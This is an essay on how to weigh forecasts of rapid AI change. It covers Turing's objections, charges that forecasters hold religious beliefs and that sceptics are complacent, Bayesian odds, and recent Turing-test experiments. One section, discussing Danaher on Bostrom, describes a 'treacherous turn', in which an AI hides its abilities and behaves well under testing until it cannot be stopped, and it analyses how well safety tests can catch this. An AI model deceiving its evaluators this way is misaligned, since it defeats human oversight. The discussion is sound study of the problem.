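# How to weigh forecasts of rapid AI change: the charges of religious belief and of complacency

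## The two accusations and what is being judged

A forecast of rapid AI change is a prediction that, within years or a couple of decades, artificial intelligence will change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. AI with effects on that scale is called *transformative AI*. People who make such forecasts are often accused of holding a religious belief, and people who dismiss them are accused of complacency. Both accusations are about the person, so a reader judging the forecast needs to know what, if anything, they add.

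### Turing's two objections

Religion and complacency came up early in the debate about AI, though both were then attributed to people who doubted that machines could think. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then answered the objections he expected, starting with a "theological objection" and a "heads in the sand" objection.

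The theological objector holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and that God has given a soul to every man and woman but to no animal or machine, so neither can think. Turing accepted none of this but replied in theological terms. He argued that the objection restricts God's omnipotence. God could give an elephant a soul if He saw fit, though one would expect Him to give it a suitably improved brain as well, and the same reasoning applies to machines. Engineers who built a thinking machine would no more usurp God's power than parents do by having children. Turing then set this reply aside as speculation and turned to history. In Galileo's time, people quoted Joshua and the Psalms to refute Copernicus. That argument looks futile with present knowledge, but Turing added that before this knowledge existed, it "made a quite different impression".

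The other objector argues that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so we should hope and believe that nobody can make one. Turing thought that people seldom put it so openly, but that the feeling affects most of those who consider the question at all. He expected it to be strong in intellectuals, because they value the power of thinking and base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought the argument was too weak to need refuting, and wrote that consolation would be more appropriate, perhaps from the transmigration of souls.

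So in 1950 the religious argument was used to deny that machines could think. Turing suspected that this argument was popular because of the same wish for human superiority that lay behind the other objection. He also remarked that people who held either objection "would probably not be interested in any criteria". A critic who argued from mathematical logic might accept the game as a basis for discussion, but someone whose reasons had nothing to do with what machines do could watch a machine win it and see no reason to reconsider. Turing himself gave a date and a percentage for what he expected of computers.

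### The charges in autumn 2026

Critics now associate religion with people who forecast rapid AI change, rather than with those who doubt them. The essayist Sam Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, starts from an interview in which Elon Musk predicted that "Money won't matter in 2036". Kahn at first took this for an economic forecast from a man with access to the leading laboratories. But he saw no particular reason to expect AI to abolish money by that date, and decided that it was a preacher's promise of an ideal age, made by somebody with products to sell. On his account, the technology industry produces an "end times scenario" and presses everyone else to accept its terms. Other critics make the more precise philosophical claim that belief in a coming superintelligence is *fideistic*, meaning that people hold it on faith, without adequate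 argument or evidence.

*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, makes the charge of complacency. Alexander reviews remarks made since 2019 by Pinker, a psychologist and prominent sceptic, and accuses him of finding further progress implausible at each stage, shortly before the next generation of systems achieved it. By Alexander's account, the two disagreed in 2022 over whether larger language models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. Pinker guessed that they would not, but GPT-4 could do the sum. Alexander grants that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling argument for expecting it to do so "right here". He accuses Pinker of repeating a guess that had already failed, rather than of disbelieving because the truth would be dreadful, as Turing's objector does.

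In his reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quoted the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. He pointed out that 2027, which Alexander and his co-authors had called their single most likely year, was about six weeks away, though he allowed that their median dates were somewhat later.

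That exchange moves between how fast AI will advance and whether it will kill people, and the accusations often do the same. Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) reports that Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, spoke in September of "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult". He was attacking the prediction that AI will end humanity. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) likewise attacks people who deny a danger. But someone can expect enormous, rapid change and also expect it to go well, as Musk did in his remark about money.

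The forecast of speed is itself several claims. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three:

- Within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and the feedback will speed up progress. The usual name for this is *recursive self-improvement*. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expected a "superhuman AI researcher" sometime in 2027, as Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, summarises its forecast.
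- The process will quickly yield *superintelligence*, systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.
- Superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives, perhaps by compressing a century of technological progress into a decade.

Williams notes that each claim combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. A sceptic can therefore accept the direction of all three and still reject the dates. The claims also form a chain, so believing the first is not by itself a reason to believe the last.

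### What Fisher and Severini think the quarrel is about

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Mark Fisher and John Severini of Georgetown University try to explain why well-informed people disagree so widely about AI. They ask only whether its effects will be transformative, not whether they will be good or bad, and sort the answers into two camps, each with a strong and a weak form.

*Strong transformationalists* hold that a radical transformation is inevitable. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1983 that the outcome was more certain than the technical route to it. Ten years later he named three mechanisms: accelerating technology, an explosion of machine intelligence, and competition to get there first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil added a law of history. Any single technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then levelling off, but he argued that each new technology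 builds on the last with a steeper curve, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. *Weak transformationalists* think the same transformation is likely but not guaranteed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, their main example, argued that it depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible.

*Weak sceptics* also believe in forecasting technology over long periods, but dispute the rate or the model. Theodore Modis, who applies S-curves to a wide range of subjects, argues that Kurzweil has mistaken the steep middle of such a curve for an exponential. Modis's own 2005 forecast that internet use would level off at around 72% of the population proved too low for the United States, where it has since passed 90%. *Strong sceptics* doubt that anyone can make meaningful long-range predictions about technology, or think that nearer-term questions should come first.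 Fisher and Severini place the philosopher Margaret Boden in this group, along with the economist Daron Acemoglu, who deliberately limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

A strong sceptic of Boden's kind declines to forecast, which is different from forecasting that nothing will happen. The four positions therefore do not form a scale from "certainly" to "never", and the sceptic gives no number to average with Kurzweil's.

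Fisher and Severini argue that the camps disagree mainly about the history and future of technological change, and much less about the machines. They reduce the dispute to three questions that they say science cannot settle by proof: whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and whether we could recognise one; over what span of time it makes sense to predict technology; and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or slow down. They give a simple model for the third. As technology grows more complex, it creates new bottlenecks, and innovations break through them. If bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, progress stagnates; if the two keep pace, growth is steady; if innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier and growth runs away. They cite economists who estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. This counts against runaway growth, but growth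 can still continue as long as enough additional researchers, human or otherwise, join the work.

The thesis dates from January 2025 and fits some parts of the later dispute better than others. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) writes that enlarging language models will not be nearly enough and that many key technical innovations are missing. This is a claim about machines that events could prove wrong. Williams, on the other side, cites measurements of how long a software task AI systems can complete. But tests of today's systems can't show how long a measured trend will last, so people have to turn to history to judge that, and there the thesis seems right.

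Fisher and Severini also think that transformationalists carry the heavier burden of argument. Anyone who believes that AGI (artificial general intelligence, which they define loosely as AI that matches or surpasses humans across a range of tasks) is on the horizon has to defend three claims: that machine intelligence is feasible and identifiable, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that technology continues to improve exponentially. The strong form of the belief requires certainty about all three, and they write that the argument then draws more on "a sort of faith in technology" than on science. They consider the weaker form difficult but defensible. They stress the burden partly because companies and states that think AGI is inevitable will race to build it first, and so help to bring it about.

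The point about the burden of proof is sound for Kurzweil, whose forecast spans cosmic history. It is weaker against a forecast for the next two or three years, which depends on a recent trend continuing for that long, not on a law of history. A heavier burden on one side also doesn't excuse the other from supporting its view. Anyone who puts the chance below 1% is making a precise claim about the future too, and should explain which step in the forecast will fail and how they know.

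### Three meanings of "serious attention"

People who say a forecast deserves serious attention may mean that it is worth investigating, that it is too probable to ignore, or that somebody should act on it.

Investigation is the easiest to justify. Turing defended his own guesses by arguing that conjectures do no harm as long as their author keeps them apart from proved facts, and that they "suggest useful lines of research". Fisher and Severini take the same attitude to a view they find hard to defend. They criticize historians and social scientists for leaving the long-run questions to the technology industry, and ask them to study those questions.

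A further commitment is that the forecasts have a non-negligible probability of being right. Williams doubts the speed and scale of all three claims he lists, but he knows of no decisive argument against them and concludes that sceptics must accept that the forecasters might be right. Newport is more dismissive, but even he writes that we do not know whether superintelligent machines are possible. That is much weaker than his title, since one would give a fairy tale a probability of zero.

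Whether to act depends on the stakes, what the available measures would achieve and their drawbacks, as well as on the probability. An easy precaution may be justified against a one-in-twenty chance, even though a one-in-four chance may justify nothing if no one can usefully prepare. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy scholar quoted in the British magazine Prospect, objects that rules built around "a future fantasy" distract governments from the technology and the corporate power in front of them. He may be right, but this distraction would be a drawback even if the forecast were fairly probable, so it is no evidence that the forecast is false. Williams, by contrast, thinks the mere possibility should count heavily in collective decisions.

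### Priors, evidence and odds

To put a probability on a forecast, one needs a starting point and a way to revise it. The *prior* is the probability that a person gives to a claim before counting the evidence at hand. The *likelihood ratio* says how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that the claim is true set against the chance that it is false:

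odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Then evidence arrives that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. Counting cases gives the same result. Take 100 such claims, of which 10 are true and 90 false, and suppose the evidence turns up for 60% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. It then turns up for 6 true claims and 18 false ones, so 6 of those 24 claims, or 25%, are true.

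Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate, however striking it looks. The prior matters just as much. A person who starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, and the same evidence takes them to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still finish at 25% and 3%. Fisher and Severini trace the dispute to competing views of technological history, which in these terms is a difference in priors, along with some disagreement about likelihood ratios.

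Forecasters who take the *outside view* base a probability on the record of similar cases, for instance by counting how many past technologies changed the world as quickly as their promoters promised. Those who take the *inside view* reason from the details of the case itself, such as how fast AI systems are improving and which parts of AI research they still cannot do.

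## When the charge of religion or of complacency counts as an argument

Showing that people believe a forecast for bad reasons can at most cancel the evidence their belief provided. Suppose that in the earlier example, the reader raised the chance from 10% to 25% because many well-informed people believe the forecast. Then somebody shows that these people long for a paradise and would have believed the forecast whether or not it was true. Their belief stops counting as evidence, so the reader should go back to 10%, but has no reason to go lower.

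The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of rejecting a belief because of its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said that he found the ring structure of benzene in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream was a poor reason to believe in the ring, but chemists soon had better ones. A belief's origin does matter when it shows that people would hold the belief whether or not it were true, as with the people who long for paradise. Even then, the origin is only a reason to give their opinion no weight. The reader still has to judge any measurement or argument they offer separately.

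Critics who call AI forecasts religious may mean that the forecasts resemble and descend from religious doctrines, that believers have no grounds for their belief, that believers accept no evidence against it, or that the belief gives them a community and a purpose.

### Resemblance and descent

*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) compares ancient Jewish and Christian texts, such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, with popular science books by Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In the ancient texts, good people suffer under evil forces. God will soon defeat those forces and set up a new kingdom, where the faithful will live forever in glorified bodies. In the modern books, people suffer because their bodies are slow, forgetful and mortal. Technology will soon let them upload their minds to machines and live forever in cyberspace. Moravec and Kurzweil also promise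 to resurrect the dead, through simulations detailed enough to count as the original people. In their books, evolution guarantees the outcome, as God does in the ancient texts.

Geraci, who teaches religious studies, wants the public to notice the religious content of Moravec's and Kurzweil's predictions because he thinks it affects what governments pay for, whether or not the predictions are accurate. He does not infer that the predictions are wrong. By his account, Kurzweil and other advocates led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology research. In Japan, he writes, Shinto and Buddhist traditions make it easy to think of a robot as having a spirit, and Shinto priests performed rituals when some factories introduced their first industrial robots. Those traditions affected how people received the robots but not what the robots could do.

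The resemblance to religion is also closest in claims that a forecast of rapid change doesn't need, such as that people will upload their minds or simulate dead relatives. An AI system could take over most AI research even if neither ever happens. Geraci notes that some of the writers he groups together, such as the engineer Kevin Warwick, expect people to add computers to their brains rather than leave their bodies behind.

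Other critics trace current beliefs about AI back to Christian ideas about technology. An essay in Vox, which draws on the historian David Noble's book *The Religion of Technology*, begins with the ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Eriugena. He taught that God made Adam in his image partly by making him a maker, so people could recover Adam's perfection through the "mechanical arts". Medieval monasteries took up the idea. In the thirteenth century, Roger Bacon sought an elixir that would give people something like the resurrected body that the apostle Paul had described. Three centuries later, Francis Bacon rejected alchemy as unscientific but still expected technology to overcome death. According to the historians whom Vox cites, this tradition continues through Kurzweil to the heads of today's AI companies.

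This history is a poor reason to doubt AI forecasts, because it would discredit experimental science as well as Kurzweil. The same monks built the first known tide-powered water wheel, and experimental science also descends from Francis Bacon. The Vox essay argues more modestly that an idea is not wrong for being religious, but that people who know its history can see that particular people devised it for particular purposes and that other ideas are available.

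In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Moynihan, a historian of ideas about human extinction, connects the quarrel to one between two German philosophers. Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern idea of progress is Christian teaching about the end of the world in secular form, and therefore illegitimate. Moynihan calls this strategy "genealogical undermining". Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the idea of progress was not taken from religion. The apocalypse had repeatedly failed to arrive, and people gradually came to see history as something they made themselves, through discoveries and inventions. The idea of progress replaced the expectation of an apocalypse, and people then stretched it to answer questions that religion had taught them to ask, such as what history is for.

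Moynihan thinks that something similar may be happening with AI. He finds plenty of theology in the debate: medieval theologians worried about a God whose power no moral rule could bind, much as some researchers now worry about a superintelligence indifferent to human interests. But he distinguishes extinction from apocalypse, which completes the moral order of the universe. Extinction ends that order and leaves a physical world in which nobody values anything. The fear of extinction is therefore a modern idea, and the religious parallels do not rule out extreme risk from AI. He asks people to watch instead for distortion, especially the hope that a well-behaved superintelligence would bring history to a final and perfect state. He suspects that he stretched his own ideas this way at the end of his 2020 book.

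His approach is useful because a reader can apply it to each claim in a forecast separately. The claim that "AI will answer every question and end all disagreement" fills a gap that Christianity left behind, and a reader brought up in a Christian culture may find it more natural than the evidence warrants. It therefore needs closer scrutiny than "AI systems will do most AI research by 2030", which fills no such gap, even when the same person makes both claims.

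Some critics try to strengthen the comparison with religion by looking at three groups who predict catastrophe. Evangelicals who expect the world to end soon rely on scripture, and the dates drawn from it have repeatedly proved wrong. Climate scientists also predict disasters, but their models have matched later temperatures well, and they reason from measurable causes, such as the warming effect of carbon dioxide. These critics group AI researchers with the evangelicals because the field has a record of broken promises and its members predict a sudden break in history.

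This comparison doesn't depend on religion. The critics trust climate scientists because of their record and their causal models, and would presumably still trust them if every climate scientist were a fervent believer. AI researchers' broken promises are likewise part of their record, and should affect the starting probability given to their forecasts. The point about a break in history is also worth keeping, but it applies to forecasts that AI will accelerate its own development many times over, not to those that extend a measured trend by a year or two.

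### Whether believers have any grounds

The *Singularity* is the usual name for the point at which machine intelligence rapidly overtakes human intelligence. In a 2011 abstract, *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord argued that people who believe in it have neither proof nor evidence. The Bringsjords and Paul Bello expanded the argument for *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, which also included replies from two defenders of the idea.

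The Bringsjords and Bello start with a class of events that are weighty, unseen and temporally removed, meaning that they would be profound by almost any measure, nobody has observed them, and they lie far off in time. In Western philosophy the main examples are the miracles of Christianity, but the Singularity also fits the description, whether or not it is religious. They allow three bases for believing in such an event. A rationalist requires a deductive proof or argument, an empiricist requires direct perception of the event itself, and a fideist believes without evidence, or even against it. Each position has stronger and weaker versions. For example, a strong rationalist wants at least one outright proof, while a moderate one accepts an argument whose conclusion is "evident".

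No one has perceived the Singularity, so its believers need an argument. The three authors examine one by the philosopher David Chalmers, whose first premise is that human-level AI will exist eventually unless something prevents it. Their objection uses infinite-time Turing machines, imaginary computers that can complete infinitely many steps. If human minds have this power and engineers build AI only from ordinary computation, it follows mathematically that AI can never reach the human level. These suppositions are consistent, so Chalmers's premise is not certain. They also hold that an argument is only as strong as its weakest inference, and they conclude that believers are fideists whether or not the Singularity happens.

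Michael Anissimov, one of the two who replied, disputed the supposition about human minds. He argued that cognitive scientists have decades of evidence that the brain works like an ordinary, massively parallel computer, and that few scholars support the alternative. He is probably right, but the Bringsjords and Bello needed the supposition only to be possible, because they set out to show that the premise was uncertain. They succeeded, but that achieves little, because an uncertain premise can still be very likely.

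Vernor Vinge replied that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics. Scientists aim to combine reasoning with experiments that could prove them wrong, but they can rarely do this for the future of engineering. Planners instead work with several scenarios and watch for symptoms and benchmarks that would favour one over another. Vinge did not mind that some of the people involved may be acting partly on faith, because without such entrepreneurs there would be fewer failures but also fewer or later innovations. He also answered the complaint that nobody had said how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence. His example was a machine that can pass Turing's test, sped up greatly. He called this "weak superhumanity", and it gives sceptics something definite to dispute.

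Vinge has the stronger argument in this exchange. No forecast can meet the empiricist's standard as the Bringsjords define it, since nobody perceives the future. Strong rationalism also excludes nearly every forecast. A geologist who expects a large earthquake on a particular fault within a century has no proof and has not felt the earthquake. She has a record of past earthquakes and a theory of how strain builds up, and nobody calls her a fideist. If the standard allows her kind of reasoning, the question becomes how good the reasoning about AI is, and a believer can answer it by presenting that reasoning.

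The charge of religious belief still fits strong transformationalists, who are certain of the outcome, and anyone who forecasts a date but can't explain where it came from. But the charge is about a person's reasons at a given time, so it can stop being true. Someone who believed without data in 2012 may have had some by 2026, and a critic would then have to examine that data.

### Arguments that no evidence can touch

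Danaher, who sympathises with the people he criticises, makes a more serious comparison with religion in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). He found a pattern in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that he recognised from debates about the existence of God.

Those debates concern the problem of evil. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only where some greater good required it, yet some suffering looks pointless. The philosopher William Rowe gives the example of a deer that suffers unseen in a forest fire. Critics argue that suffering that seems pointless probably is, so God probably does not exist. *Sceptical theists* reject this inference from "seems" to "is". They argue that human beings understand very little and that God may have reasons we could never grasp.

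Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that it could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to seize resources people depend on. Critics replied that developers could keep the AI in a sealed environment, test it many times, and release it only if it behaved well. Bostrom answered with the idea of a *treacherous turn*. A clever enough unfriendly AI would realise it was being tested and behave well until nobody could stop it, so good behaviour does not show that an AI is safe. Danaher points out that Bostrom, like the sceptical theist, denies that we can infer how things are from how they appear, and does so by appealing to our limits and to the powers of a superior mind.

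This creates a practical problem for sceptical theists. If seemingly pointless suffering may always serve some unknown good, it is unclear how a sceptical theist who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree could be sure that she should help. Danaher thinks that the treacherous turn creates a practical problem too. Bostrom suggested that an AI might hide its abilities and fail hard tests on purpose. In that case, some existing system might already be dangerous and waiting to act. Danaher gives Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson as possible examples.

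This leads to a paradox. One response is that the conclusion is absurd, so we should give up or revise the idea of a treacherous turn and go back to cautious testing. The other is that Bostrom is right but has not gone far enough, and that we should shut down AI research and hope no system has already crossed the threshold. Danaher does not choose between them, though he sees a reason to find the second more persuasive here than in the case of God. A believer thinks God made everything, so everything we see is some evidence of His intentions, whereas we learn much less from a few observations of an AI in a box. Danaher asks both sides to decide how much weight a mere possibility deserves. He adds that legitimate concerns about AI can survive his criticism.

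Likelihood ratios help to distinguish a weak test from a belief that no test could change. Suppose that a safe system would pass a given test 99% of the time and a deceptive one 95% of the time. Someone who began with even odds and saw a pass should now put the chance of safety at about 51%, so the test provides very little evidence. If researchers design a test that a safe system would still pass 99% of the time but a deceptive one only half the time, a pass would raise the chance from 50% to about 66%. Someone who accepts both calculations takes deception seriously and can still learn from experiments. But if someone insists that a deceptive system would pass every test anyone could devise, no test result could count against their belief, and the comparison with religion is then a valid criticism.

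Danaher was writing about danger. A forecast of rapid progress is easier to test, because it would count against the forecast if AI systems stopped improving. But a forecaster could make this forecast immune to evidence too, by explaining every disappointing result as a sign that the systems were hiding their abilities or that laboratories were keeping their best systems secret.

### Belonging, prophets and a promised date

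Geraci also looks at what these beliefs do for the people who hold them. He borrows the term "authentic fake" from the historian of religion David Chidester, who uses it for fraudulent practices that still do genuine religious work, such as building communities and giving people a sense of purpose. Kurzweil has called his own work a spiritual quest and has written about the need for a new religion. When Singularity University, which he co-founded, opened its first graduate programme in California, more than 1,200 people applied for 40 places. Vox reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, once mused publicly that much of the "breathless enthusiasm" for AGI might be "misplaced religious impulses".

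In her chapter of the collection by Eden and colleagues, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot proposed a motive for believing in the Singularity. Psychologists who work on *terror management* hold that people who know they will die need a way to control their fear, and often find it by believing in immortality and in powerful protectors. Proudfoot suggested that the Singularity offers the same comfort, with neuroscience and AI in place of revelation. She added in a note that this does not make the Singularity hypothesis false. Her theory explains only hopeful believers, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone gets no relief from the fear of death. A critic would need another motive to explain that belief, perhaps the satisfaction of living at the most important moment in history.

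The exception to the genetic fallacy might apply in these cases, but the critic has to show that it does, by showing that believers don't respond to evidence. Showing that the belief is comforting is not enough, since people also find comfort in true beliefs. If believers' confidence stayed the same through years when AI barely improved and years when it improved quickly, that would suggest that something other than AI was sustaining it. But their opinion deserves some weight if they moved their dates later when progress was slower than they expected and earlier when it was faster, even if they also enjoy belonging to a group that shares the belief.

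Belonging to a group can also reduce how much its members' opinions add to the evidence. If one informed person's opinion triples the odds that a forecast is right, a second person who reached the same opinion independently triples them again, to nine times the original, but one who merely adopted the first person's view adds nothing. The opinions of a thousand members of one community who have read the same few books may therefore count for no more than a handful of independent ones, even if every member is honest and clever. The same applies to a university department or a newspaper where everybody takes it for granted that the forecasts are nonsense.

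Critics also object to forecasts that give dates. One reader of a column by the science writer Michael Shermer complained of "the eschatology of a *date* (2045, really?)". Some religious movements have set dates for the end of the world, but a date also lets other people find out that a forecaster was wrong. Proudfoot notes that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, writing in 2007, thought that a coordinated effort might bring the Singularity by about 2016. It did not come, though Goertzel could reply that no such effort was made. Kurzweil's forecast that a machine would pass Turing's test by 2029 had no such condition. If a follower made excuses after a date failed, that would be better evidence of faith than the date itself.

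### The complacency charge under the same tests

People accused of religion often return the accusation. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen described the debate about AI risk as partly "a particular kind of religious discourse in a secular age". The neuroscientist Erik Hoel replied in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, that the deniers were the ones with the religious inclination. He suspected that deep down they believe, as many religions have taught, that humans stand above biology and that our place at the top is assured. Anissimov had made the same charge against the Bringsjords and Bello in 2012, arguing that people feel humans are special and then look for arguments to support the feeling.

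Rejecting the sceptics' doubts because they seem complacent is the same genetic fallacy. Turing also suspected such a motive, but that doesn't make their doubts false. If a critic could prove that sceptics would doubt AI forecasts no matter what happened, their doubts would no longer count as evidence. The forecasts would then be no more probable than they were before anyone consulted the sceptics.

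Hoel's question also doesn't apply to many of the people he wants to answer. In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, published a special report on the Singularity. According to Geraci, most contributors agreed that the brain is a computer and that a machine could in principle equal it, but almost all of them thought this was centuries away at the earliest. They did not think brains were magic, so it would have been better to ask them how they arrived at "centuries".

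People also commonly dismiss these forecasts because they sound strange. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* offers two explanations of why the public is so calm about the Singularity. People may be refusing to accept a hard truth, or those in power may have recognised the theory as science fiction, because a science-fiction writer, Vernor Vinge, proposed it and its imagery comes from the genre. The point about fiction has some force, since novelists choose ideas that make good stories, and an idea's appearance in many novels is therefore no evidence for it. But it doesn't count against the idea either, and Vinge was also a computer scientist.

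A strange prediction may deserve a low prior, since most strange predictions fail. But a reader should count the strangeness only once. Suppose someone starts at 1% because the idea sounds absurd, then dismisses each new piece of evidence because it points to something absurd. He is counting the same fault repeatedly, which makes his belief as immune to evidence as the one Danaher warned about. Shermer (2012) made a similar mistake when he wrote, in *In the Year 9595*, that the Singularity is "10 years away … and always will be". This is fair as a joke about people who keep postponing their dates, but as a forecast it could be proved wrong only if the Singularity happened.

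Claims that machines "cannot" do something are often better than this, because they can be proven wrong. Hoel recalls being convinced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's argument that AI systems based on fitting curves to data could never understand causal reasoning. A few years later, he writes, GPT-4 could easily reason about causes. Pearl's defenders can answer that GPT-4 learned from human writing, which is full of causal reasoning that people had already done, so his point about fitting curves to raw observations still stands. They may well be right, but his claim was a poor guide to what the system could do, which is what an employer or a government wants to know.

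Hoel then makes the opposite mistake by concluding from the failure of proposed limits that there is probably no limit to how intelligent larger networks can become. Several such failures are a reason to distrust the next person who proposes a limit, especially if the argument is similar. They don't show that no limit exists, or that engineers will overcome any that remain by a particular year.

### What became of the toddler

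In their 2011 abstract, Bringsjord and Bringsjord offered a philosophical argument, but they also counted an observation as evidence against the Singularity. They wrote that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery of any computing machine with designs on natural-language communication".

The claim was true in 2011, and anyone could check it, but it has not been true of written language for several years. By 2023, according to Hoel, GPT-4 wrote better academic essays than most people and did well on hard economics exams whose questions had appeared nowhere else. The Bringsjords and Bello had also proposed a milestone, a machine that writes a program when given a simple function in standard mathematical notation. Vinge thought in 2012 that this was already within reach, and language models now do it routinely. Toddlers still learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words a language model needs, and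 they connect words with things they can see and hold. These advantages may matter for some forecasts, but the Bringsjords were writing about communication.

Someone who lowered the probability of the Singularity in 2011 because machines could not hold a conversation now has to at least undo that change. The later success should also raise the probability somewhat, because a machine's success is evidence if its failure was. The toddler example also shows how quickly this kind of evidence can go out of date. The Bringsjords described the machines of 2011 accurately, but their proposition covered roughly a century, and the abilities of machines in one year are weak evidence about a whole century unless there is some reason to expect them to stay the same.

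It is harder to say how much the success should count for, because that depends on what each sceptic had expected. Selmer Bringsjord had already conceded in 1992 that machines would eventually pass Turing's test, though he gave no date and would have chosen a very conservative one. Someone who always expected machines to talk well but never to surpass us would find fluent conversation about equally likely whether or not machines will surpass us, and would be surprised only by how early it came. A machine's ability to converse also doesn't show that it can do original research, let alone keep improving its successors. The other half of the Bringsjords' case, that the abstract arguments for the Singularity are weak, doesn't depend on how machines compare with toddlers.

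### Questions for either side

A reader can put the following questions to a forecaster or a sceptic without first deciding who is devout and who is complacent:

- Would you accept this argument from the other side? Anyone who dismisses forecasters for wanting immortality should be willing to see sceptics dismissed for wanting to feel special, and the reverse.
- Which parts of your view would survive if you removed everything you hope for or fear? A forecaster might have to give up the end of death and keep the automation of research. A sceptic might have to give up the uniqueness of the human mind and keep a doubt about the dates.
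- When a prediction fails, do you change your estimate or change the test? Vinge complained that critics call a milestone trivial only after a machine has reached it. Forecasters do much the same when a date passes and they choose a new one with undiminished confidence.
- Has your confidence ever gone down? Nobody can know in advance that all the evidence will be favourable, so a person whose confidence has only ever risen, through good years and bad, has probably been ignoring some of it.
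- What observation would lower your confidence, and has it happened since you first gave your view? The Bringsjords named one in 2011, and it has happened. A forecaster should name one too, before the date arrives and in enough detail that other people could agree on whether it had occurred.

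## Turning a story about the future into claims that can be checked

A forecast can be checked only if it specifies an event, a date, a test that decides whether the event has happened, and a probability. Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036 has a date and a rough event but no test, so two people in 2036 could agree on every fact about the economy and still disagree about whether he was right. A checkable version might give a 30% chance that fewer than one in five American adults will be working for pay by the end of 2036. If Musk rejected that version, he would have to explain what he did mean.

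A dated forecast is hard to check unless it also specifies what would count as its coming true. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* cites Vernor Vinge's prediction that the Singularity would arrive between 2005 and 2030. People who disagree about what counts as the Singularity could still be arguing in 2031 about whether he was right.

### Turing's forecast and its outcome

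In 1950 Turing supplied three of the four. He believed that in about fifty years, people would be able to program computers to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. The 70% is part of the test, and Turing gave no figure for his confidence in the forecast itself. He also predicted that by the end of the century, educated people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". That prediction has a date but no test, and nobody can score it without first deciding whose opinion counts.

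Two cognitive scientists have run experiments very close to the test in the first prediction. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported their first results in March 2025, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a longer version. The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages on a split screen with a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose which one was human. The analysis covered 1,023 games of up to five minutes each.

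The result depended heavily on the instructions the researchers gave the AI. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, interrogators identified it correctly only 27% of the time and took it for the human the other 73%. With the same instructions, Meta's Llama 3.1 did about as well as its human rivals, and interrogators were right 44% of the time. When the systems had no character to play, interrogators were right about 64% of the time against GPT-4.5 and 62% against Llama. Both rates still meet Turing's figure of 70%, but undergraduates alone did better than that against both systems.

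Turing's figure is a low bar. The researchers also included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine. They could, but the online workers identified it correctly only 73% of the time, so ELIZA came within three points of meeting Turing's prediction. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a looser online game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a bot. They recognised the bots only 60% of the time.

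*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite result with a stricter procedure. The researchers removed the time limit, brought participants into supervised rooms and excluded students of computer science and philosophy. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in 36 of 37 games. The researchers also ran the game Turing had used as his model, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Interrogators were right in only 16 of those 37 games, no better than guessing. Turing had asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine as with the man, and GPT-4-Turbo fell far short of that standard.

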